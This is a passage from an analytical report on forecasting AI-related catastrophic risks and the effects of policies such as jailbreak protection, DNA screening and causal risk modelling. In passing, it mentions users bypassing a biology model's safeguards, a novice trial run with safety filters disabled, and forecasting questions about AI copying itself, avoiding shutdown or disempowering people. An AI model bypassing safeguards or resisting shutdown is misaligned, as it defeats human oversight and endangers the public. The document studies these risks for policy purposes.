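- Relative reduction: 0.85 / 1.25 = 68%
- Share of the added risk removed: 0.85 / (1.25 − 0.3) = about 89%

The institute bases its conclusion that safeguards nearly cancel the increase from AI on the 89%. The experts' medians imply that the safeguards prevent about two in three epidemics, rather than the nearly nine in ten that the 89% might suggest.

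The 89% figure may overstate the share of AI-related risk that the safeguards remove, because DNA screening could also stop attackers who don't use AI. Suppose all of the 0.3% has nothing to do with AI, and screening cuts it to 0.2%. Then AI accounts for 0.2 points of the remaining 0.4%, so the safeguards have removed 0.75 of the 0.95 points that AI added, or 79%.

All these reductions are differences between group medians, so the typical expert may have expected a larger or smaller one.

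An important strength of the question is that experts had to assume the same AI ability with and without the safeguards, so they could not treat the safeguards as a sign that AI had become more dangerous. The two scenarios could still differ in other earlier events, such as a failed attack that prompted governments to act.

The 1.25% is harder to interpret because it is conditional only on what AI can do. Some experts may have assumed that governments would respond to those capabilities by adopting safeguards. If the median expert put a 30% chance on that response, the risk without safeguards would have to be about 1.6%, since 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 1.6% is roughly 1.25%. The safeguards would then reduce the risk by about 75%.

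A government also has to consider how likely the scenario is. If it estimates a 10% chance that AI will enable half of non-experts to synthesise influenza by 2028, then the 0.85-point reduction contributes only 0.085 points to the expected benefit of acting now. The safeguards would presumably help in other scenarios too, but how much can't be inferred from the 68%.

### One figure for several measures

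The institute's written findings give only a combined figure for the two safeguards, a 68% reduction in risk, which is compatible with very different effects for each. If the safeguards work independently, the fractions of risk they each leave must multiply to 32%. Each might remove 43% on its own, or one might remove 60% and the other 20%. If they mostly stop the same attackers, either one alone could achieve nearly the full 68%. A government with the money and staff for only one safeguard needs to know how much each would reduce the risk by itself.

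The Forecasting Research Institute mentions only jailbreak protection and DNA screening in its headline result, but the scenario also required leading models to have closed weights, which is a much more demanding policy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt open models and use them privately, outside any regulatory regime. If a government made companies protect their proprietary models but left open models alone, its policy would be weaker than the one the experts assessed, and the 0.4% estimate would no longer apply.

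The forecasters behind the study's medians also disagreed widely, judging by a later survey from the same institute. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a similar outcome was, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. A 68% reduction from 1% is 200 times as many percentage points as the same reduction from 0.005%.

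### A capability that arrived early

In another of the 13 scenarios, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI did this by early 2026. Most participants did not expect it until after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio checked and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025.

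This was a large error about the pace of AI, in a field the experts knew well. We can infer little from it about whether they were right that safeguards would remove 68% of the risk, but their 0.3% estimate is now out of date by their own reasoning. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5% if AI passes the test, and then learns that it has passed, should move to 1.5% unless they have also learned something reassuring.

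The later survey suggests that forecasters did not do this. Parry and colleagues began it after August 2025, when the o3 result was public, and the median forecast was still 0.3%, for an outcome that was slightly easier to meet. They surveyed a different group, though, and some respondents may not have known about o3. The 1.5% may also have been a forecast for a world that had changed more. People who expected no AI to pass the test until the 2030s would have seen a pass by early 2026 as a sign of startlingly fast progress in everything else, but when a model did pass, the rest of the world looked much as it had before.

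A high test score may also be a poor measure of how much an AI model helps a beginner in a laboratory. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Researchers ran a trial because it was still unclear whether beginners could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

### The laboratory trial

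The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

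From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main outcome. The difference was far from statistically significant.

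Other results were more favourable to AI. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

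The trial was too small to determine whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

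The trial's results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models had a very large effect on novices, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The forecasts in the safeguards study were for a scenario in which AI had enabled at least 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Nothing in the trial suggests that those models could do that.

### Who forecast the trial best

Parry and colleagues asked their 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results before they came out. This was an unusual chance to test forecasters on a causal effect in almost the same field as the policy question.

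| Median forecast of completion | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Every group overestimated how well the novices would do with AI. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true success rate was probably no higher than about 13%, so chance doesn't explain the overestimates. The forecasts for the internet group were better. That group's true rate was probably between 2% and 15%, a range that includes the superforecasters' 8% but not the virologists' 30%.

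Superforecasters predicted both success rates best, and the virologists, who knew the most about the work, did worst. Experts may forget how hard a technique is for someone who has never tried it. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues resampled the answers, superforecasters still gave the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples.

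The groups are harder to rank by how well they predicted the size of AI's effect. The trial makes it unlikely that AI raised the success rate by more than about seven percentage points, so the differences in the table are all too large, though the superforecasters came closest. The predicted ratios all fall within the trial's very wide range for the main result (0.24 to 2.62), and the virologists' 1.3 is the closest both to that result and to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The virologists' median forecasts of how many novices would finish were badly wrong, but the ratio between them was reasonable. One trial with nine finishers is too small to show whether that was skill or luck.

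The direction of the error still matters for policy. If experts generally expect AI to help attackers more than it does, they will overstate the absolute reduction in risk from safeguards, though not necessarily the relative reduction.

### Forecasts of an epidemic after the trial

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median forecast of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By Parry and colleagues' own count, 26 of the 65 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change, and nine raised theirs, although they write in their summary that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates. Among the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial most accurately (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts), the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

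That response was modest, given that the AI group's result was a fifth of what the median respondent had expected. It may still have been sensible, because the forecasts were for 2028 and the trial tested 2025 models. The respondents may also have thought that novices were never the main danger.

They still thought novices' skills mattered. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, the median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. A fivefold increase in novices' success therefore slightly more than doubled the forecast risk, and a tenfold increase roughly quadrupled it.

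The 1.3% is almost the same as the 1.25% that experts in the safeguards study gave for an AI that helped half of non-experts synthesise influenza. The tasks were different, but most of the later respondents expected success in one to be correlated with success in the other. The match makes it less likely that the 1.25% was peculiar to one panel or wording. Both numbers could still be wrong, since both groups could have relied on the same published arguments.

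The answers about outbreaks also moved closer together in the follow-up survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to respondents having seen each other's predictions, but the survey does not show how much each contributed.

The respondents agreed even more closely about what a repeat of the trial would find. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026, and half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%. They had overestimated the models of 2025 and now expected very little improvement in five years.

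Later evidence suggests that this correction may have gone too far. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of what the trial's participants asked the models and the answers they got. The models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also found that the models frequently recommended the wrong materials in one of the core tasks. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

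Many people had attributed the trial's result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. If that were the whole explanation, better models would make little difference, but if bad advice was a large part of it, a novice with a 2026 model might do considerably better than 7%. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn biosecurity professionals against relying on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. But a novice with accurate advice can still fail to complete an experiment. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

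### What the trial leaves untested

An epidemic needs much more than a novice who succeeds in a laboratory. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, divides the risk from a lone attacker into six quantities:

- how many people there are with a given level of training;
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
- what share would be caught or stopped;
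- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

The trial provides evidence only about the share of people who could make a virus, and that evidence is partial. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the steps as separate tasks. Hong and colleagues caution that the results don't show whether anyone could carry out a whole project alone. They also advise against using the trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. The trial included no trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

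No laboratory trial can measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. Experts can look up decades of cybersecurity incidents, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that there is no comparable record of biological attacks, so estimates of biological risk depend more on reasoning about events that have never happened. It recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity experts.

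These gaps leave the overall risk very uncertain. Righetti estimates the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI could coach people in both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added further safeguards, the estimate would be about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Even a perfect measurement of novices' laboratory skills would leave much of this uncertainty.

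### Whether the safeguards hold

The trial also did not test safeguards, because the researchers had turned off the models' safety filters for everyone in the AI group. To measure the filters' effect, a trial would need a third group that used the same models with the filters on. Researchers could then calculate how much of the advantage from AI the filters removed, but only if the models clearly helped the unfiltered group.

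Another study, in which novices worked on biology problems on a computer instead of in a laboratory, provides some evidence about model safeguards. Scale AI reports that nearly 90% of participants met no meaningful barriers when they looked for information that could serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes. This is a bad sign for a forecast that depends on models refusing to help. However, the figure comes from participants' own reports, and a model can reasonably answer many dual-use questions while still refusing to help someone prepare an attack. The forecasting scenario also required special protection against jailbreaks, which might work better than the safeguards these participants encountered.

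A rule that covered only general-purpose chatbots would leave out specialised AI models for biology. According to CSIS, users have already bypassed the safeguards of one such model, and few of the others have any.

DNA screening has a longer history. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades of largely voluntary screening in the United States with no binding enforcement, although recent executive action has given mandatory rules political momentum. Staff at IFP, a think tank, ordered a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome and received it at a shared office without being asked any questions. This shows that at least one company's checks were inadequate, although a single order doesn't reveal how often screening fails, and a fragment is far from a complete virus.

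A legal requirement would extend screening to companies that don't do it now, but CSIS warns that comparing orders with lists of known threats will probably miss some future sequences designed by AI. The 0.4% forecast was for 2028, so experts had to judge how good screening would be by then, as well as how many companies would be doing it.

Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that estimates about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a broadly similar ratio for the United States. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports a screening law. But nobody has counted the attacks that screening prevents, so any such ratio depends on an assumed number and can't serve as an independent check on the experts' forecast.

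## Breaking the question into trees and risk models

The experts in the epidemic study gave one figure for several safeguards together, which doesn't show how they thought the safeguards would work. Researchers can instead break a question about a catastrophe into smaller ones. A conditional tree sets out earlier events that would change a forecaster's estimate. A causal risk model sets out the steps that must happen for the catastrophe to occur, so researchers can see which ones a policy would interrupt.

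### From an interview to a tree

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The tree's final question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the population falling below 5,000. Interviews took about an hour and usually went like this:

1. The interviewee gives a probability for extinction.
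2. They think of events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, that are at least 10% likely and that would raise their estimate a lot.
3. They choose the best of these events and say what their estimate would be if it happened.
4. They do the same for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, following one path of increasingly strong warning signs.

The researchers then rewrote the interviewees' ideas as 75 questions that someone could later answer yes or no, which sometimes changed the meaning. One expert's warning sign was AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith had defined it. The final question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such an AI existed, which has a clear answer but is about one person's opinion.

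Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers drew up a shortlist, and the same eight people then spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained. Seven of them later estimated the risk of extinction for all 16 combinations of four events. Two of those events were:

- a panel of experts concludes that pathogens capable of causing extinction will soon be practical to make at fairly low cost;
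- AI systems kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the danger.

On average, the seven put the risk of extinction at 0.94%. They gave a 2.82% chance that both events would happen, and in that case would raise their estimate to 6.21%. If neither happened, they would cut their original estimate roughly in half.

### What an answer is worth

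McCaslin and colleagues define a question's value of information as the amount a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of the final outcome. If the estimate moves from p to q, the size of the change is

K(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the estimate stays the same. The value of information is the average of K over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is.

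Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 4% and sees a 20% chance of a serious AI incident by 2030. (These numbers are invented.) The tree has two branches:

| By 2030 | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 20% | 12% | 0.0553 |
| No incident | 80% | 2% | 0.0063 |

The two branches must average to the forecaster's current estimate, and they do, since 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0553 + 0.8 × 0.0063 = 0.0161.

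That number means little by itself, so the researchers divide it by the most the forecaster could learn, which is the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For a 4% risk, this maximum is −0.04 ln 0.04 − 0.96 ln 0.96 = 0.168, so the incident question scores 9.6% of the maximum. If the incident had only a 1% chance of happening but would still raise the risk to 12%, the score would be about 0.3%, because the forecaster would almost certainly learn only that the incident had not happened.

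### Nine times as informative

McCaslin and colleagues compared questions from the interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the average interview question was nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the average popular one (p = 0.025). Popular questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00% of the maximum. Among questions with later dates, the average interview question was eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

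With eight judges, one unusual answer can shift an average a lot. The best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from doing things such as using their money, voting or moving freely. It scored 3.55% of the maximum on average. One superforecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gave a score of 25%. The other seven judges' scores averaged about 0.5%. Without the superforecaster's answer, the interview questions' average for 2030 would fall by roughly a third. It would still be well above the popular questions' average, but no longer nine times as high.

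The researchers also chose most of the shortlisted interview questions for their high scores in the one-minute round, so the "average" is of a stronger set than the full 75. They had offered interviewees $1,000 for producing one of the best questions, while people on forecasting platforms often choose questions because they find them interesting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is unsurprising that a deliberate search for informative questions finds some.

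Different judges might also have reached a different result. All eight superforecasters put the risk of extinction below 1%. When 11 experts who were more worried rated some of the same questions, a popular one about whether AI would match human intelligence by 2040 came third out of 13, whereas the superforecasters had ranked it twelfth. The interviews probably produce more informative questions than selecting by popularity does, but the study is too small to estimate how much more informative.

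### Why an informative question may not help choose a policy

McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, so an event in a tree may signal danger without causing it, like a smoker's stained fingers. In the invented example, the incident may triple the risk estimate only because it shows that AI is harder to control than people thought. In that case, preventing the incident would not reduce the risk.

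An incident could even make the world safer by frightening governments into acting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts instead thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems disempowered people on a large scale by 2030 than if they did not. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect this type of event to provoke a useful response. In another of its studies, with many of the same people, worried participants said they would lower their estimates after a series of incidents that killed many people or did great damage.

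Effective policies can also score very badly. Suppose a treaty would halve the 4% risk, but the forecaster sees only a 2% chance that governments will sign it. Its value of information is then less than 0.1% of the maximum, over a hundred times lower than that of the incident. A researcher who used the score to choose policies would discard the treaty because it is unlikely, though a government considering whether to propose it needs to know how much it would help. One of the popular platform questions, about restrictions on computing power, scored 0.13%. The score alone doesn't show whether the superforecasters thought that restrictions would do little or that they were unlikely.

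McCaslin and colleagues' plan for a forecasting project makes the search for policies a separate step. Researchers first find informative questions and collect forecasts on them, and only then ask which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

Informative questions might still help people settle their differences about the size of the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one attempt, an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts,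 and the worried group were all subject experts. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median worried participant for 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
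| Extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. Even the small changes in the estimates had little to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

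This is a poor result but perhaps not an unusual one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by around 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

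That is an average over both possible answers, and there is a mathematical reason for it to be small. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.2%, and both see a 50% chance that METR finds the abilities. If it does, they move to 30% and 0.3%; if it doesn't, they move to 10% and 0.1%. The gap becomes either 29.7 or 9.9 points, which average 19.8, the same as today. When two people agree on how likely each answer is, and the same person stays more worried either way, the average gap doesn't change. It can shrink only if they disagree about how likely METR is to find the abilities. Even on a question that scores 5%, though, one of the two answers could bring people much closer together.

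Much of the disagreement was about things nobody will know by 2030. The groups differed on how long AI would take to become far more capable than people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The participants did not estimate the effects of policies, and people who disagree about the level of a risk can still agree on what to do. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%. But the dates in the table could lead the groups to value policies differently. A law that made AI safer only until 2060 would cover the years that most concern the worried group, but little of the period over which the sceptics think the danger is spread.

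Disagreement may also be smaller for narrower risks. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive writes that superforecasters and experts have so far agreed relatively closely on AI-assisted biological and cyber risks. These risks are also easier to break into steps.

### How a causal risk model works

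In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, a team led by the organisation SaferAI, published a method for building such models. They calculate the expected yearly damage from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of cyberattack.

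The researchers first pick a few realistic scenarios that cover different ways AI might help attackers, because kinds of attacker, target and method can combine in hundreds of ways. They break each attack into steps, using a public catalogue of what hackers do. They then use records of past attacks to estimate every quantity for attackers with little or no help from AI.

The researchers then ask experts how AI would change those quantities. They tie each question to a task in a cybersecurity test, because "How much will AI help?" is too vague. For example, if a certain task is the hardest an AI can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that AI to succeed in developing a particular type of malware? Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, giving a range and a best guess each time. When a new AI takes the test, the researchers can look up the corresponding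 estimates without asking the experts again.

A network joins the steps. If attackers must complete two steps, the model multiplies their probabilities. If they can try two routes independently and need only one to work, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The model can also make attackers choose one route and give up the other, for instance because trying both would expose them.

The researchers run a Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the final answer. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from the ranges that expert gave, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

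Using one expert's estimates at a time matters because some experts give higher probabilities than others at every step. If one expert gives each of three steps a 90% chance of success and another gives each 30%, their estimates for the whole attack are 73% and 3%, which average 38%. If the researchers first averaged the experts' estimates at each step, they would get 60% per step and 22% for the whole attack.

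A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so in the cyber study Murray and colleagues had nine human experts estimate the effect of AI for only one of the nine risk models. They also used language models as simulated experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. Where the researchers could compare the two, the language models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of AI's effect on quantities such as the number of attackers were often much lower.

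In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. The totals also measure damage in money rather than the probability of catastrophe, so a policy could halve the average damage by stopping small frauds without reducing the risk of an attack on a power grid. The method paper warns that the estimates probably understate the total risk where a few enormous attacks account for much of the harm, and recommends modelling those attacks separately.

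### When attackers switch routes

A researcher can estimate a policy's effect by changing the step the policy targets and rerunning the model. Everything before that step stays the same, so the reasons a government adopted the policy can't distort the comparison, as they can in a conditional forecast.

In an example with invented numbers, ten groups each try twice a year to shut down a power grid with help from AI. They can get into the power company's network by phishing, which means tricking an employee into giving them access, or through a flaw in its software. Phishing works 30% of the time and the software route 20%. Once inside, a group has a 10% chance of causing a blackout. If all the groups use phishing, their 20 attempts a year cause 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6 blackouts on average.

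Suppose a new rule makes AI companies block help with phishing, and phishing's success rate drops from 30% to 6%. How much safer this makes the power grid depends on what the attackers do next.

| What the attackers do | Blackouts a year without the rule | With the rule | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using phishing | 0.60 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Use whichever route works better | 0.60 | 0.40 | 33% |
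| Try both routes in every attack | 0.88 | 0.50 | 44% |
| Switch to the software route and attack three times a year instead of two | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |

The experts could agree on every probability in this example and still disagree about whether the rule removes most of the risk or none of it.

Routes that the model leaves out are harder to deal with. Suppose attackers could also bribe an employee, which works 25% of the time. They don't try this while phishing works better, so the model matches the number of blackouts exactly without including bribery. After the rule, the attackers switch to bribery and cause 0.5 blackouts a year. The real reduction is 17%, half of what a model with only the phishing and software routes would predict. Neither checking the model against past attacks nor running a simulation would have revealed the mistake, because bribery doesn't appear in the past attacks,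 and widening the ranges for phishing and software flaws doesn't add it to the model.

Risk modellers sometimes add a term for causes they have not thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. They also leave out the link between an attack's chance of success and how many people try it, which could make a policy look less effective than it is. If half of the groups gave up when phishing became less effective, and the rest moved to the software route, there would be 0.2 blackouts a year, a reduction of 67%.

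Anyone using a model like this for policy therefore also needs to ask experts what they would do instead if the easiest route were blocked. People who have carried out or investigated attacks may be better able to answer than people who know a lot about AI.

### Whether smaller questions give better answers

The method paper gives reasons for and against breaking a risk into finer steps. Small questions are easier to think about, and they show which step an attacker finds hardest. They also let researchers replace opinions with available measurements. In the fine-particle study, experts estimated only how deadly the pollution was, because air quality models and death records supplied the rest.

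On the other hand, someone who has watched many break-ins may have a good sense of how often they succeed without being able to list all the ways in. Making that person estimate each way in separately can lose some of their knowledge. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the same small step, so the combined figures may describe an attack that could never happen. Murray and colleagues recommend stopping at the larger step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

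Their evidence that experts can judge individual steps is encouraging but slight. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. This shows that one expert could spot false estimates in a familiar field, but not that a many-step model gives a better total than a direct estimate.

The conditional tree study is weak evidence that breaking up a question can change the answer. Before the superforecasters estimated all 16 combinations of events, their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25%. Afterwards it was 0.94%. Two of the seven roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the other five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues think that working through the scenarios may have caused the increase, but more than six months passed between the two estimates, and AI was in the news during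 that time. Nobody can tell whether the higher figure is more accurate. The superforecasters also often struggled at first to make their conditional forecasts consistent with their overall estimates.

Long chains of probabilities are especially sensitive to small errors. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and each has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened. The total risk is 12%. An expert who cautiously says 50% at every step gets 1.6%, less than a seventh of the true figure, though none of the six answers looks unreasonable.

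Experts can make the same mistake if they estimate a step's chance of success and forget that the earlier steps have already succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of three steps 90% of the time, while the rest complete each step 10% of the time. The average chance for each step is 50%, and multiplying gives 12.5% for all three. The real figure is 36.5%, because attackers who get past the first step are probably skilled, which raises the average chance at the second step to 82%.

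The estimate also depends on which outcome the researcher breaks into steps. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration distrusted arguments with many steps, and one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary agreed that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another commenter replied that, in the worried group's view, "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". If survival depends on six things that each have an 80% chance of going right, the risk of catastrophe is 74%. Multiplying the probabilities makes whichever outcome needs more steps look unlikely, so a researcher should break down both outcomes and check whether their probabilities add up to 100%.

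Some researchers doubt that single probabilities suit the problem. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI risk involves more ignorance than randomness. It gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and might have stars on up to three others. You can be sure only that the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. If a catastrophe took three steps that were each this uncertain, the risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 30%. A range that wide reflects how little is known, but a government would find it hard to use.

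Estimates of a policy's effect can be accurate despite some of these problems. If there is only one route to a catastrophe and a policy makes one step on that route 80% less likely, the policy removes 80% of the risk whatever the probabilities of the other steps, provided they stay the same. But if attackers can choose another route, the relative reduction also depends on how well that route works, and the estimate depends on whether the risk model includes it.

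Researchers can reduce the danger by asking experts to estimate the total risk directly as well as step by step, and to explain any large difference between the two. They can also include a branch for "any other route" and have experts estimate how often attackers would take it. Murray and colleagues also want to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers. One of their models already predicts that criminal groups will carry out many more ransomware attacks of a certain kind once AI can reliably solve every task in BountyBench, a cybersecurity test. The increase should be large enough for security firms to notice, so the model is probably wrong if AI reaches that level and the attacks don't increase. An increase would be harder to explain, because AI keeps improving while criminals and their targets change their behaviour too.

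## How accurate forecasts of policy effects and rare events have been

Nobody can check the ransomware prediction yet, but researchers have compared many other forecasts with what later happened. The comparisons closest to policy come from randomised trials, which measure an intervention's effect, so forecasts of that effect can be checked.

### Predicting the results of trials

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts what would make people work harder at a dull task. About 10,000 people online alternately pressed two keys as many times as they could in ten minutes. Some earned money for themselves, some for a charity, and some only heard how well earlier participants had done. The experts saw the results for three versions of the task and predicted those for 15 others.

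The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. An expert's citations, academic rank and field made no difference to accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope also questioned students and online workers, who were worse than the experts at predicting how many times people would press the keys but just as good at ranking the versions.

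Ranking was much harder in a study of gym visits. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain for *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021). About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. Outside judges, including professors of public health, failed to predict which programmes would work best. Milkman and colleagues later tested 22 text messages encouraging pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. The most effective message told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and neither experts nor the public had expected it to do best.

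The difference is probably that the key-pressing versions varied a lot, from no pay to generous pay, while the gym programmes and text messages were all plausible ideas with fairly small effects. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of any policy's relative reduction has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The forecaster will correctly order two policies that remove 40% and 10% of a risk about 92% of the time, but two that remove 25% and 20% only about 59% of the time. A panel might therefore be able to tell a strong AI policy from a nearly useless one, but be unable to pick the best of several decent ones.

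### Why forecasts of effects tend to be too high

Forecasters often expect interventions to achieve more than they do. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, 2022) analyses 126 trials of nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded letter. The trials covered 23 million people and came from two teams that run them for American government agencies. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In nudge trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, about six times as much.

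DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. A small trial can show a large effect by luck, and journals are more likely to publish that result than a small trial that found nothing. Someone who had read every published paper would therefore have expected far larger effects than the government nudges had. Most of the forecasters they surveyed overestimated those effects, but nudge practitioners were almost perfectly calibrated, presumably because they had seen many disappointing results that were never published.

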